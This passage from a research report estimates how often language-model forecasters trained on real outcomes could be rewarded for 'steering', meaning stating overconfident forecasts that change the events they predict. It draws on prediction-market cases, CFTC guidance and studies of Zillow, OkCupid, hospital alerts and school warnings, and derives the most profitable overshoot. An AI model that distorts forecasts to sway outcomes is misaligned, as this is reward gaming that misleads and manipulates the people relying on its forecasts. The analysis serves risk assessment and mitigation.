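**Elections** are beyond any single reader's control, but a forecast could shift one if many readers each respond a little. Suppose a candidate leads by two points on the eve of the vote, and the final margin has a standard deviation of three points around that lead, so the candidate's chance of winning is about 75%. If publishing 0.95 instead of 0.75 persuades one in 200 of the candidate's supporters not to vote, the lead shrinks to 1.75 points and the chance of winning to 72%. The influence slope is then about −0.14, and publishing the overconfident forecast makes it less accurate.

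With a ten-point lead, the same loss of supporters would change the chance of winning by less than 0.02 percentage points. So only close races pass the cut-off, and only if voters respond at roughly the assumed rate. That rate, one in 200, is a placeholder, and replacing it with a measured one would require experiments on voters. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because a confident forecast might draw people towards the likely winner instead of keeping supporters at home. A one-day horizon also limits the effect to forecasts published the day before the election, when most voters have already seen many others.

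**Statements and decisions by one person** are the easiest to influence. One question in the *FutureWorld* benchmark is about which of 22 words and phrases, including "Banana", "Dividend" and "TikTok", Google executives will say on the company's next earnings call with investors. Some, such as "YouTube", are almost certain to come up whatever anyone forecasts. But an executive who had seen a forecast for "Banana" could decide the outcome with almost no effort by saying the word.

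The question belongs to the benchmark, so no model received a training reward for answering it, and the binary training questions may contain few like it. But it shows that the system's sources produce such questions. We can't tell how common they are from the subject areas that Han and colleagues use for balancing, because an area such as politics would contain both election results and one person's travel plans.

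### Where US regulators draw the line

Regulators of prediction markets have had to sort questions in a similar way. CFTC staff guidance focuses on a legal requirement that exchanges list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation (JD Supra, *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*). Much of the guidance concerns sport, but it applies to every kind of event contract (Regulatory Oversight, 2026).

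On 22 September 2026, CFTC staff issued an advisory on "mention markets", where people bet on whether a named person will say certain words, attend an event or physically interact with someone. *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'* (Randall, 2026) reports that the staff presume these contracts are open to manipulation, and that exchanges must show their safeguards are adequate. The advisory contrasts them with Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, election results and aggregate sports scores, which no single person controls. The trading-industry group PTG (2026) wants regulators to refuse to approve contracts that depend only on whether an identifiable individual says a particular word or phrase.

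Staff will consider four things when an exchange proposes such a contract:

- whether the person has legal or professional duties that would deter manipulation
- whether others could pressure the person into acting
- whether the public can verify what happened
- whether the exchange has surveillance and trading limits suited to that contract

The first two apply directly to estimating u. A chief executive discussing future dividends on an earnings call has duties to shareholders, whereas a podcast host deciding whether to use a catchphrase usually has none. If other people can pressure the speaker, the forecast could affect the outcome when they read it, not only when the speaker does.

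The CFTC's categories fit some other questions less well, and a developer who copied them would miss two kinds of lever. No one person controls a rate decision, but the committee that makes it is small, and its members can read forecasts of their own decision. In an election, the lever would be many small reactions by people who don't intend to manipulate anything.

### What the prediction-market cases show

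The clearest case of a market changing an outcome is Coinbase's earnings call in October 2025. Brian Armstrong, the cryptocurrency exchange's chief executive, ended the call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Users of the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket had bet $84,000 on which words people would say during the call, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). Armstrong, the person best placed to settle those bets, had therefore learned of them while he could still affect the result.

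The existence of the question changed the outcome, but there is no sign that the forecast did, so this is still not a lever in the sense that matters for training. Armstrong read out a list of words, and presumably would have done so whether the market put "Web3" at 0.2 or at 0.9. A model trained on many such calls could learn that executives sometimes say the words people bet on. It would then state higher probabilities and score better, but by predicting what executives say rather than influencing it. To find a lever, a researcher would have to vary the price and see whether the speaker's behaviour changed in response.

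The case of George Santos, a former congressman, is weaker evidence for levers, although the CFTC treated it as market manipulation, its first such charge over a prediction market. The Kalshi contracts were on whether Santos would attend the 2026 State of the Union address (Grigera Naón, 2026). According to Akin Gump, Santos first bet on attending, then asked social media followers whether to wear a muted suit or a bedazzled one. The price of a "yes" rose, and Santos sold. After a later video in which Santos insisted on attending, the price rose again, and about 40 minutes later Santos began to bet on "no". On the day of the address, Santos posted about watching it on an airport television and sold the "no" position at a profit.

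Santos influenced the price here, but nothing in the account indicates that the price influenced Santos's travel plans. The account does suggest how a price could affect someone's plans: a higher price for "yes" would probably make "yes" less likely. If a "yes" contract costs $0.90 and pays $1, a "no" costs about $0.10. A person who can decide the outcome gains about $0.90 per contract by buying "no" and staying at home, but only $0.10 by buying "yes" and going. A model whose trades raised the price of "yes" would therefore increase the profit from making the outcome "no".

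Kalshi's rules bar anyone with even slight influence over an event from trading on it. The exchange has fined and suspended two political candidates who bet on their own candidacies. The ban stops people with influence from profiting directly, but they can still see the price.

These cases show that some people who control an outcome follow markets on it, but we cannot estimate r from them. According to Randall, US prediction markets had listed more than 1,600 event contracts by 2025, and the press reports on the conspicuous ones. No count would include an executive who said an extra word because of a market and kept quiet about it, or the many executives who never looked at the market.

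### Low, middle and high estimates

The mix of questions and the influenceable shares in the next table are assumptions. The shares apply the one-point cut-off to a one-day horizon.

| Class of question | Share of resolved questions | Influenceable, low | Influenceable, middle | Influenceable, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and sport | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Official statistics | 10% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
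| Prices | 30% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Elections | 5% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| One person's statements or decisions | 5% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| **All questions (u)** | **100%** | **1.0%** | **3.8%** | **8.1%** |

The bottom row is an average weighted by the second column. In the middle case, for example, prices contribute 0.3 percentage points, elections 0.5 and one-person questions 3.0. The low figure for one-person questions allows for decisions that are hard to reverse within a day, such as a state visit.

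For the private pipeline, r is zero in the low case, one in 100,000 in the middle case and one in 1,000 in the high case. The high case would require staff to talk about the forecasts fairly freely. For the published pipeline, the developer posts the average of the four rollouts on a public site at 20:00, and r is 0.1% in the low case, 2% in the middle case and 20% in the high case. The high case assumes that people in the news follow the forecaster. The last column again assumes that the model tries a steering forecast in 1% of episodes with a lever and that 20% of those attempts work.

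| Pipeline and case | u | r | Lever rate f | Episodes with a lever, of 10,300 | Expected rewarded steering samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, low | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Private, middle | 3.8% | 0.001% | 0.00004% | 0.004 | 0.00001 |
| Private, high | 8.1% | 0.1% | 0.008% | 0.8 | 0.002 |
| Published, low | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| Published, middle | 3.8% | 2% | 0.08% | 8 | 0.02 |
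| Published, high | 8.1% | 20% | 1.6% | 167 | 0.33 |

In the middle case, publication multiplies the lever rate by 2,000, but the published pipeline still has only about a 2% chance of producing a rewarded steering sample in eight days. In the high published case, the expected number is a third of a sample. The 167 episodes with a lever in that case come from only about 42 questions, because each question supplies four episodes. If the site posted one rollout at random instead of the average, the lever rates in the published rows would fall to a quarter of their listed values.

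Most of the uncertainty is in r, which for the published pipeline changes by a factor of 200 between the low and high cases, while u changes by a factor of eight. An audit of the actual questions would narrow the range of u, but the developer would need to know who reads the site to narrow the range of r.

Longer runs change these estimates more than any plausible correction to u. A year of the same daily cycle would produce about 470,000 rollouts. At the middle published rate, roughly 360 episodes would have a lever, and the expected number of rewarded steering samples would be 0.7. At the high published rate, there would be about 7,600 such episodes and 15 expected samples. The high private case would still yield less than 0.1. If a tenth of the model's forecasts, rather than 1%, overshot by enough to sway readers, the high published case would give about three samples in eight days and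 150 in a year, even if the model never learned to overshoot more often.

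## Estimating the lever rate when a model is retrained on deployment outcomes

In deployment retraining, people see the forecast, and may act on it, before anyone records the outcome. The forecast may therefore have helped cause the outcome that the developer trains on, as with the bank that charges risky borrowers more.

Both parts of the lever rate, u and r, tend to be larger here than in live-question training, because customers mostly want forecasts of things they can still do something about. Researchers have also measured how much several deployed predictors changed the outcomes they predicted, so this estimate can rely less on guesswork. But a high lever rate doesn't by itself teach steering, because the most common way of retraining doesn't account for the model's influence.

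### Fitting the outcomes or rewarding the forecasts

Kehrenberg and colleagues trace the study of performative prediction to a 2020 paper in which Perdomo and others dropped the usual assumption that the data stay the same whichever model a developer deploys. Let θ be a model's parameters, and D(θ) the distribution of cases and outcomes after a developer deploys that model. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average loss on data drawn from D.

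In practice, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a model's influence often surfaces as distribution shift, meaning that the deployed model meets data unlike the data it learned from. A developer who notices this will usually retrain on the newer data, as though the old model had no part in producing them. If repeated retraining settles down, it ends at a performatively stable model, which is already the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces:

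θ_stable = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_stable))

The data stay fixed in this formula while θ varies. A performatively optimal model has the lowest risk once its own influence counts, so the data change with each candidate:

θ_optimal = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

Suppose a model gives forecasts to many start-ups like the one in the earlier examples. Each has a 0.8 chance of closing its round if the forecast is 0.8, and the influence slope is 0.5. If the first model forecasts 0.6, 70% of the rounds close. A model retrained on those outcomes forecasts 0.7, so 75% close, and the next model forecasts 0.75. Each retraining halves the forecast's distance from 0.8, where forecasts match outcomes and further retraining doesn't change them.

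The expected Brier score at that point is 0.16. A model that always stated 1.0 would raise the closing rate to 90% and score 0.10, but retraining would move it away from that forecast, because 1.0 fits poorly to data in which 90% of rounds close. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) warns that stable models can be far from optimal. The optimum is also harder to find, because a developer can check stability using only the data that one model produces, while checking optimality requires knowing how the world would respond to every other model.

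The same records can therefore push two learners in opposite directions. Suppose half of the start-ups received a forecast of 0.8 and the other half 0.95, so 80% of rounds closed in the first group and 87.5% in the second. Fitting the outcomes lowers the 0.95 forecasts towards 0.875, because they were too high. But the 0.95 forecasts have a better average Brier score than the 0.8 forecasts (0.115 against 0.16, where lower is better), so a policy-gradient update that scores the forecasts the start-ups received makes 0.95 more common.

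Only the second kind of training can turn levers into rewarded steering samples. A developer who fits outcomes could have a lever rate of 100% and still reinforce nothing of the sort. The same is true of a policy-gradient learner that samples fresh forecasts for old cases, since nobody received the fresh ones. (A value-based learner could also pick up the effect of forecasts from such records.)

### Crediting one forecast with one outcome

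A model can have a large effect on the world even if none of its individual forecasts has a lever. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation system that causes a jam by sending everyone leaving a concert down the same side road. Changing the forecast for one driver would leave the road just as congested. In their bank example, some customers change their payment patterns because they know a model will assess them, and they would do so whatever risk it assigned them. Neither effect passes the intervention test for an individual forecast.

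Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, use "outcome performativity" for the narrower case in which a decision about one person affects that person's outcome. For example, a dropout warning can lead a school to tutor a pupil, which can affect whether the pupil graduates. With data on thousands of pupils, a learning algorithm can compare the outcomes that followed higher and lower forecasts for similar cases.

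In the start-up example, stating 0.95 instead of 0.8 improves the expected Brier score by 0.045. With 500 start-ups in each group, chance differences between the two averages have a standard deviation of about 0.017, so the improvement is usually detectable. With one start-up in each group, the standard deviation is 0.38, more than eight times the improvement. A public forecast of a single election is like the case with one start-up in each group. Even if the forecast shifted the result, the developer would have only one outcome to learn from, and every rollout on the question would share it.

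When a deployed model makes forecasts about individuals, it normally gives each person only one, so there is no group of rollouts for the same person, each with its own outcome. The baseline has to come from other people, and because some people are easier to predict than others, the comparison is noisier than the start-up figures suggest.

### When influence improves the score

Fybish and Susnjak contrast two kinds of hospital forecast. A prediction that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. This forecast is self-fulfilling, so its influence slope is positive. A prediction that a patient will soon be back in hospital can lead to extra follow-up care that prevents the readmission, which makes the forecast self-defeating and its slope negative.

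A forecaster can gain more from a positive slope than from a negative one of the same size. Influence can lower the expected Brier score, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), by keeping the forecast p close to the actual chance q or by making the outcome more certain. With a positive slope, raising the forecast from 0.8 towards 1 also raises the chance. With a negative slope, the chance moves in the opposite direction from the forecast, and the growing gap between them cancels most of the benefit. A slope of 0.5 lets the start-up forecaster improve its expected score from 0.16 to 0.10. With a slope of −0.5, its best expected score is 0.149, which it gets by forecasting 0.725 and so raising the chance to about 0.84.

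So a self-defeating forecast can still reward steering, though less. A negative slope also makes forecasts swing up and down over repeated retraining. At a slope of −0.5, a first forecast of 0.6 leads to 90% of rounds closing, so the next model forecasts 0.9 and the one after that 0.75. The swings shrink as the forecasts approach 0.8. If the slope were steeper than −1, the swings would grow.

### Self-fulfilling predictors: house prices and dating matches

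Zillow, an American property website, publishes estimates of the market value of 104 million homes, which it calls Zestimates. It also feeds asking and sale prices back into the estimates. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, followed about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh for two years. Expensive homes would have high estimates even if nobody read them, so they used three changes Zillow made to its algorithm in 2019, which moved most estimates abruptly while the homes stayed the same.

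Among 17,364 homes listed that year, a 1% higher estimate before listing led sellers to ask for 0.733% more. In a stricter test using only homes listed within about a month of a change, Fu and colleagues found an increase of 0.579%. Once a home is listed, Zillow revises the estimate to reflect the asking price, and buyers see both numbers. Among 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.081% for a given asking price. The effects on whether a home sold and how quickly were measured too imprecisely to distinguish from zero.

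These percentages are the price equivalent of an influence slope, and they suggest that the slope depends heavily on when the estimate appears. An estimate that appears after the seller has chosen a price has a slope of about 0.08. An earlier one could have a slope of about 0.7, because homes with 1% higher asking prices sold for about 0.94% more, and 0.733 × 0.94 ≈ 0.69. The 0.7 is only a rough guess, because Fu and colleagues isolated the effect of the estimate but not that of the asking price.

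The effect seems to run in the same direction outside those three cities. Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, studied 120,482 sales around Philadelphia and also found that sale prices responded to outside shocks to the estimate. People relied on the estimate more when their private information made it hard to agree on a price.

Errors in this loop die out because all the slopes are below 1. Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 similar homes and raised the estimates by 20% on average. Asking and sale prices jumped, then returned to their old levels after about 60 simulated weeks. Zillow also tends to remove an estimate that is far from the asking price, which would stop the most extreme attempts at steering from influencing prices.

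The dating site OkCupid ran a more direct test by lying to users about its predictions. The site shows each pair a match percentage that is supposed to predict how well they will get on. Rudder (2014), a co-founder of the company, describes in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* how it told pairs with a true match of 30% that their match was 90%. According to *OKCupid* (Malysz, 2016), this raised the chance of a first message from 14.2% to 16.9%, and the chance that a first message led to a conversation of at least four messages from about 10% to 17%.

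The Society Pages (2014) reports that OkCupid then extended the test to pairs with true matches of 30%, 60% and 90%, and showed them a random rating that was wrong two-thirds of the time. Refinery29's *OkCupid Has Been Messing With Your Mind* (2014) reports that pairs with a true match of 90% who saw 30% reached a conversation 16% of the time. Bad matches who believed they were good ones did so at about the same rate.

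The displayed figure rose by 60 points and the share of first messages that led to a conversation rose by 7, which gives a slope of about 0.12. The slope is only about 0.02 if we count all pairs who saw the rating, since about 1.4% of those who saw the true 30% reached a conversation (14.2% × 10%), compared with 2.9% of those who saw 90%. Both slopes are rough estimates, because a match percentage isn't a stated probability of a conversation and Rudder gives no sample size.

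### Self-defeating predictors: hospital alerts and dropout warnings

Hospitals use risk scores to decide which patients need attention before they deteriorate. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) examined a score that, when it passes a threshold, alerts nurses and doctors, who then review the patient together. The study covered 9,938 patients in four units of one hospital. It used regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above the threshold with patients just below it. These patients are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold suggests that the alert caused it.

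Among the 963 patients in the main analysis, all close to the alert threshold, the alert reduced emergencies such as transfers to intensive care by 10.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the effect is probably real but could be small. It may not extend to other patients, since the course of those near the threshold may be less obvious to the medical team, according to an interview about the system (Stanford Medicine, 2024). Alert fatigue, a concern also raised in the interview, would weaken the lever if a model learned to raise alarms more often.

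Wisconsin's dropout warnings have had little or no measured effect. In 2012, the state's education department began estimating each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It places about 11% of pupils in a high-risk category and 6% in a moderate one, and recommends that schools help the high-risk group first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) applies regression discontinuity to the boundaries between categories, using districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

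Moving a pupil from moderate to high risk raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6; 1,888 pupils). Moving a pupil from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.1; 2,746 pupils). Both estimates suggest that the warnings were self-defeating, but they are also compatible with no effect.

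Earlier randomised trials were not much more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues summarise one that covered 73 schools and roughly 38,000 students, in which about half the schools adopted an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in the schools that adopted it, but other measures, such as suspensions, were unchanged. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

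The forecasts did reach schools, since more than two-thirds of Wisconsin's districts use the system regularly. The problem seems to come after that. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may lack the guidance and resources to turn a warning into effective help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response, so we can't tell from the data how often a warning led to action.

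The accuracy of the forecasts is an unreliable measure of their influence. Wisconsin's scores consistently understate pupils' chances of graduating, as they would if warnings succeeded. But among White pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, the typical score was about 0.35. Category effects of 2.2 and 4.8 points are far too small to explain that 45-point gap, so most of it must come from something else, such as a badly calibrated model.

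The Wisconsin numbers also show how a self-defeating warning could reward steering. Suppose the 4.8-point estimate is correct, and a pupil would have an 83% chance of graduating if placed in the moderate category, which is that group's average. A forecast of 0.81 puts the pupil in that category and has an expected Brier score of 0.142. A forecast of 0.75 triggers the high-risk category and raises the chance to 87.8%, for an expected Brier score of 0.124. A learner that minimised its expected Brier score would therefore exaggerate this pupil's risk, and the pupil would benefit. In Hudson's intensive-care example, the incentive was instead to avoid triggering extra care, because the forecast that triggered it was so far from the risk that remained afterwards.

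Wisconsin retrains its models every year on the five most recent cohorts with known graduation results. But the training fits the models to past outcomes, so it doesn't reward exaggerating risk. Scarce resources would also limit the effect of any exaggeration, since a school with ten tutoring places can't tutor more pupils just because the model flags more.

### Ranges for f and β

The influence slope is awkward to define when an intervention has a threshold, because a tiny change in the forecast can switch the intervention on. The slopes for hospitals and schools in the next table assume that the forecast changed by 20 percentage points and crossed the threshold. Assuming a 40-point change instead would halve these slopes.

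| Predictor | Measured effect | Approximate β |
|---|---|---|
| Zestimate shown before listing | 1% higher estimate: 0.73% higher asking price | up to about 0.7 |
| Zestimate shown after listing | 1% higher estimate: 0.08% higher sale price | 0.08 |
| OkCupid match percentage | 30% shown as 90%: conversations per first message rise from 10% to 17% | 0.12 per message, 0.02 per pair |
| Hospital deterioration alert | 10.4 points fewer emergencies | −0.5 (−1.0 to −0.04) |
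| Wisconsin high-risk category | 4.8 points more graduations | −0.24 (−0.58 to 0.10) |

None of these studies reports a lever rate, but some contain data that help estimate it. In Wisconsin, f depends on how much the model might change a forecast. A large enough change would put almost any pupil in a different category, so f could be close to two-thirds, the share of districts that use the system. But lowering every forecast by six points, the width of the moderate band, would move only the 6% of pupils in that band into the high-risk group. If two-thirds of them are in districts that use the scores, f is about 4%. In the hospital, about 10% of patients were near enough to the threshold to be in the main analysis.

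A developer with better records could estimate f from the number of people who respond. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) defines a performative response rate, m/n, as the share of people in a sample who changed their behaviour because of a prediction, such as drivers who took another route. This rate is lower than f, which also includes people who could have responded but didn't. To show that the prediction caused the change, the developer would need an experiment, such as withholding some forecasts at random.

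These numbers may not carry over to language-model forecasters, because none of the predictors is a language model and each slope comes from a single domain. The hospital's slope comes from four units with a dedicated procedure for responding. A language model can explain its forecast and answer objections, which might persuade more people to act. But its users can also ask a second model or check a prediction market, which might reduce its influence. Yu's finding suggests that influence will be strongest on questions where users have few other sources of information.

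The ranges below are therefore judgements, with the measured slopes as a guide to the size of β. They assume 100,000 forecasts that people received and that a policy-gradient learner then scored as given. They also assume, as before, that 1% of forecasts with a lever are steering attempts. Each attempt is assumed to overshoot by 15 percentage points, for example by giving 0.95 instead of 0.8, so it changes the outcome with probability 0.15 × β.

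| Case | f | β | Forecasts with a lever | Chance that an attempt works | Expected rewarded steering samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: a public forecasting app whose users are mostly curious | 1% | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.03 |
| Middle: a business tool, sometimes used for the customer's own decisions | 10% | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| High: forecasts about individuals, sent to whoever is responsible for them | 70% | 0.5 | 70,000 | 7.5% | 53 |

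The middle lever rate is about 130 times the middle rate for live questions with published forecasts. The expected number of rewarded samples rises by a smaller factor, because the earlier estimates assumed that 20% of attempts work. With a 15-point overshoot, a 20% success rate would require a slope of 1.3, which is steeper than any in the table of measured effects. Using a slope of 0.1 for live questions as well would divide the earlier counts by about 13.

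All three rows treat the levers as self-fulfilling. In medicine and education, where a warning usually leads to help, many levers would be self-defeating, and the same number of successful attempts would improve the average score by less. The 1% may also be too high for a deployed product, because developers often reduce the randomness of a model's answers, and a model that gives nearly the same forecast every time rarely gives an unusual one.

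The number of usable forecasts, N, depends on how long outcomes take and which ones the developer sees. Homes in the Boston and Pittsburgh data took a little over ten weeks to sell, whereas Wisconsin waits more than four years to learn whether an eighth-grader graduated. By then the model that made the forecast is long out of use. Lenders never see some outcomes at all. Fybish and Susnjak point out that if a bank refuses an applicant because of a high predicted risk, nobody finds out whether that applicant would have repaid. The forecast led the bank to refuse the loan, but it adds nothing to N because it never enters training.

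## How much reward steering earns when levers are rare

A count of rewarded steering samples leaves out the reward lost when attempts fail. In the middle case for deployment retraining, the influence slope is 0.1, and the model tries to steer by stating 0.95 for a start-up funding round that has a 0.8 chance of closing. This forecast raises the chance to 0.815. Compared with stating 0.8, the model earns 0.64 more in the 1.5% of attempts where the round closes because of the forecast, 0.04 more in the 80% where it would have closed anyway, and 0.26 less in the 18.5% where it still fails. On average, an attempt lowers the reward by 0.009.

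A learner that averaged over many such attempts would learn to avoid them, even though some succeed. A smaller overshoot would have increased the average reward, and its size can be calculated algebraically.

### The most profitable overshoot

Forecasts are usually assumed not to influence events. This assumption goes back at least to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites. The calculation below drops the assumption and adds the lever rate. It is new except for a special case that Chan published.

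Let p be the honest probability, meaning that the event has chance p when the model states p. The model states p + δ instead. In an episode with a lever, the chance moves to p + βδ, so the expected Brier score is

(1 − β)²δ² + (p + βδ)(1 − p − βδ).

An honest forecast has an expected score of p(1 − p). Subtracting the new score from the honest one gives the change in expected reward:

with a lever: β(2p − 1)δ − (1 − 2β)δ²

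without a lever: −δ²

The term β(2p − 1)δ is the benefit of making the outcome more certain. It grows in proportion to the shift, while the loss grows with the square of the shift, so when there is a lever, a small enough shift increases reward unless p = 0.5. At that point, a small push in either direction makes the outcome hardly any more certain. When p is below 0.5, a downward shift increases reward if the lever is self-fulfilling.

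For the start-up, with p = 0.8 and a slope of β = 0.1, any overshoot below 0.075 raises the expected reward. The best overshoot is 0.0375, a forecast of 0.8375, which gains about 0.0011. At slopes above about 0.29, the best forecast is 1.0. If stating 1.0 makes the event certain, the model gains the full 0.16, about 140 times as much as with a slope of 0.1.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, derives the same best shift for the case in which every forecast has a lever. Chan also proves that whenever a forecast pulls the chance towards itself, a forecaster can score higher by departing from honesty under every strictly proper rule, not just the Brier score, except where p is 0, 0.5 or 1. In a second model, confident forecasts pull the chance towards 0.5, as in the earlier election example, and the best forecast is less extreme than the honest one.

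### Dilution by episodes without levers

A model that can't tell which episodes have levers has to use the same shift in all of them. Its average change in reward is the lever formula weighted by f plus the other formula weighted by 1 − f:

fβ(2p − 1)δ − (1 − 2fβ)δ²

This is the lever formula again, with fβ in place of β. The best shift is

δ = fβ(2p − 1) / [2(1 − 2fβ)],

as long as fβ is below 0.5 and the forecast stays between 0 and 1. With p = 0.8, β = 0.1 and a lever rate of 1%, the best shift is 0.0003, so the model would state 0.8003 instead of 0.8.

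Chan's model includes audits, which give an expert an expected penalty proportional to the square of the distance between the forecast and the honest probability. Chan doubted that anyone could impose such a penalty on an algorithm, but training does so automatically in episodes without levers. At a lever rate of 1%, there are 99 of these episodes for every one with a lever, and in each of them a forecast that is δ away from the honest probability lowers the expected reward by δ².

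| Case, for an event with p = 0.8 | Best forecast | Average gain per training episode |
|---|---|---|
| f = 1%, β = 0.1, model cannot recognise levers | 0.8003 | 0.00000009 |
| f = 1%, β = 0.1, model recognises levers | 0.8375 where there is a lever | 0.00001 |
| f = 1%, stating 1.0 settles the event, model recognises levers | 1.0 where there is a lever | 0.0016 |
| f = 10%, β = 0.1, model cannot recognise levers | 0.803 | 0.000009 |
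| f = 70%, β = 0.5, model cannot recognise levers | 1.0 | 0.03 |

At a lever rate f of 1%, a model that recognises levers gains about 125 times as much from steering as one that doesn't. This ratio grows as levers become rarer, because the first model's gain falls in proportion to f, while the second's falls roughly with the square of f.

The last two rows use the middle and high cases for deployment retraining. In the high case, dilution offers no protection, and the policy that earns the most reward is to state 1.0 for every such start-up, whether or not anyone will act on the forecast.

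A model may also only partly recognize which episodes have levers. The reward for steering then depends on the lever rate among the episodes the model treats alike. In the middle case for published live questions, the overall lever rate is 0.08%, but it is 1.2% among questions about one person's statements or decisions. If a model learned to treat those questions differently, its best shift on them would still be only about 0.0004. If the prompt named the forecast's reader, though, the model could use that to separate nearly all the episodes with levers from the rest.

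Thresholds weaken the protection too. Suppose that investors see the forecast in 1% of episodes, and that any forecast of 0.81 or more leads them to raise the chance that the round closes from 0.8 to 0.9. Stating 0.81 instead of 0.8 gains 0.062 in those episodes and loses 0.0001 in the others. The average gain is about 0.0005, thousands of times what a smooth lever offers at the same rate, and stating 0.81 raises the average reward whenever levers appear in more than about 0.16% of episodes. Steering can therefore be worthwhile even when levers are very rare, if the model's forecast is already close to a threshold.

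### How far influence can pull the best forecast

These results fit the general bounds that Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals the event's chance once the forecast is known. For the start-up, 0.8 is a fixed point. With two outcomes and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast x differs from the chance it produces by at most β times the distance between x and 0.5.

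The example reaches this limit exactly. Stating 0.8375 produces a chance of 0.80375, and the gap between the two is 0.03375, which equals 0.1 × (0.8375 − 0.5). The largest possible gap is half the slope. With β = 0.1, it occurs for an event with an honest probability of about 94%, for which the best forecast is 1.0 and the resulting chance is 95%.

Oesterheld and colleagues allow the forecaster to average over circumstances it is uncertain about, so the same bound, with the average slope fβ in place of β, applies to a model that can't recognise levers. At a lever rate of 1%, even levers with a slope of 1 could move the best forecast at most half a percentage point from the average chance. The bound depends on the steepest slope, so it doesn't guarantee a small shift where the chance jumps at a threshold.

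Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations in which every forecast influenced its outcome. In the two-outcome case, they varied both the slope and the fixed point from 0 to 1. The largest gaps matched the bound up to a slope of 0.5. At higher slopes the gaps shrank, because forecasts cannot go below 0 or above 1 and the chance follows the forecast more closely.

The five-outcome experiment used 1,000 random linear relationships between forecast and outcome, and 948 runs finished within the time limit. On average, the best forecast was a straight-line distance of 0.100 from the resulting probabilities and 0.152 from the fixed point. With two outcomes, a distance of 0.1 is a gap of about seven percentage points. The strength of influence in these runs ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.8, whereas a lever rate of 1% and a slope of 0.1 give an average slope of only 0.001.

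Some scoring rules can limit the remaining incentive on yes-or-no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues show that these rules can bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as desired, but they have to make accuracy matter exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. A model trained on one could therefore become inaccurate over much of the probability scale. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point.

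### When several rollouts share one outcome

The gains so far come from comparing a steering forecast with an honest one in a separate episode. Training with a group baseline instead compares rollouts on the same question, and these are all scored against one outcome because a real event happens only once. Han and colleagues do this in *FutureWorld*, with four rollouts per question.

Suppose two rollouts forecast 0.75 and 0.85 for the start-up, and the developer publishes their average, 0.8. The same round determines both rewards. The reward for 0.85 minus the reward for 0.75 is 0.2Y − 0.16, where Y is 1 if the round closes and 0 otherwise. That difference averages zero when the chance of closing is 0.8, so training favours neither forecast. If each rollout had its own audience and its own outcome, the chance would be 0.795 after the 0.75 forecast and 0.805 after the 0.85 forecast, and the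 higher forecast would earn 0.006 more on average.

The general case follows from expanding the reward for a forecast x. Because Y is always 0 or 1, Y² equals Y, and

−(x − Y)² = −x² + 2xY − Y.

When a single forecast moves its own outcome, the slope of the expected reward with respect to x is

2(q − x) + β(2x − 1),

where q is the chance that the forecast produces. The first part pulls the forecast towards that chance, and the second is the steering push. At x = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the steering push is 0.06.

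Subtracting the group's average reward removes the −Y term, which is the same for every rollout, and turns 2xY into 2(x − x̄)Y, where x̄ is the group's average forecast. A more likely event then helps rollouts that forecast above x̄ and hurts those that forecast below it by the same total amount, so no rollout gains simply because the group made the event more certain.

Suppose the forecasts in a group of G rollouts come independently from a distribution with mean m and variance v, and the developer publishes either their average or one of them at random. If q is the chance when the published forecast is m, and the chance changes in a straight line with the forecast, a rollout that states x has an expected advantage over the group baseline of

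(1 − 1/G) × {2(x − m)(q − m) − (1 − 2β/G)[(x − m)² − v]}.

The first term favours forecasts on the side of m where the actual chance lies. The second favours forecasts near the mean, which narrows the spread but doesn't move the mean if the spread is symmetrical. The steering push β(2m − 1) is gone, and training moves m towards the fixed point. This formula is also an original calculation, and no experiment has tested it on a language-model forecaster.

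Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group mean leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged and multiplies its size by 1 − 1/G. Their proof assumes that the rollouts are independent of the outcome, which is true for the resolved questions they train on. The assumption fails when there is a lever, because a rollout that moves the outcome also changes the rewards of the other rollouts. Subtracting the group mean then removes that shared effect.

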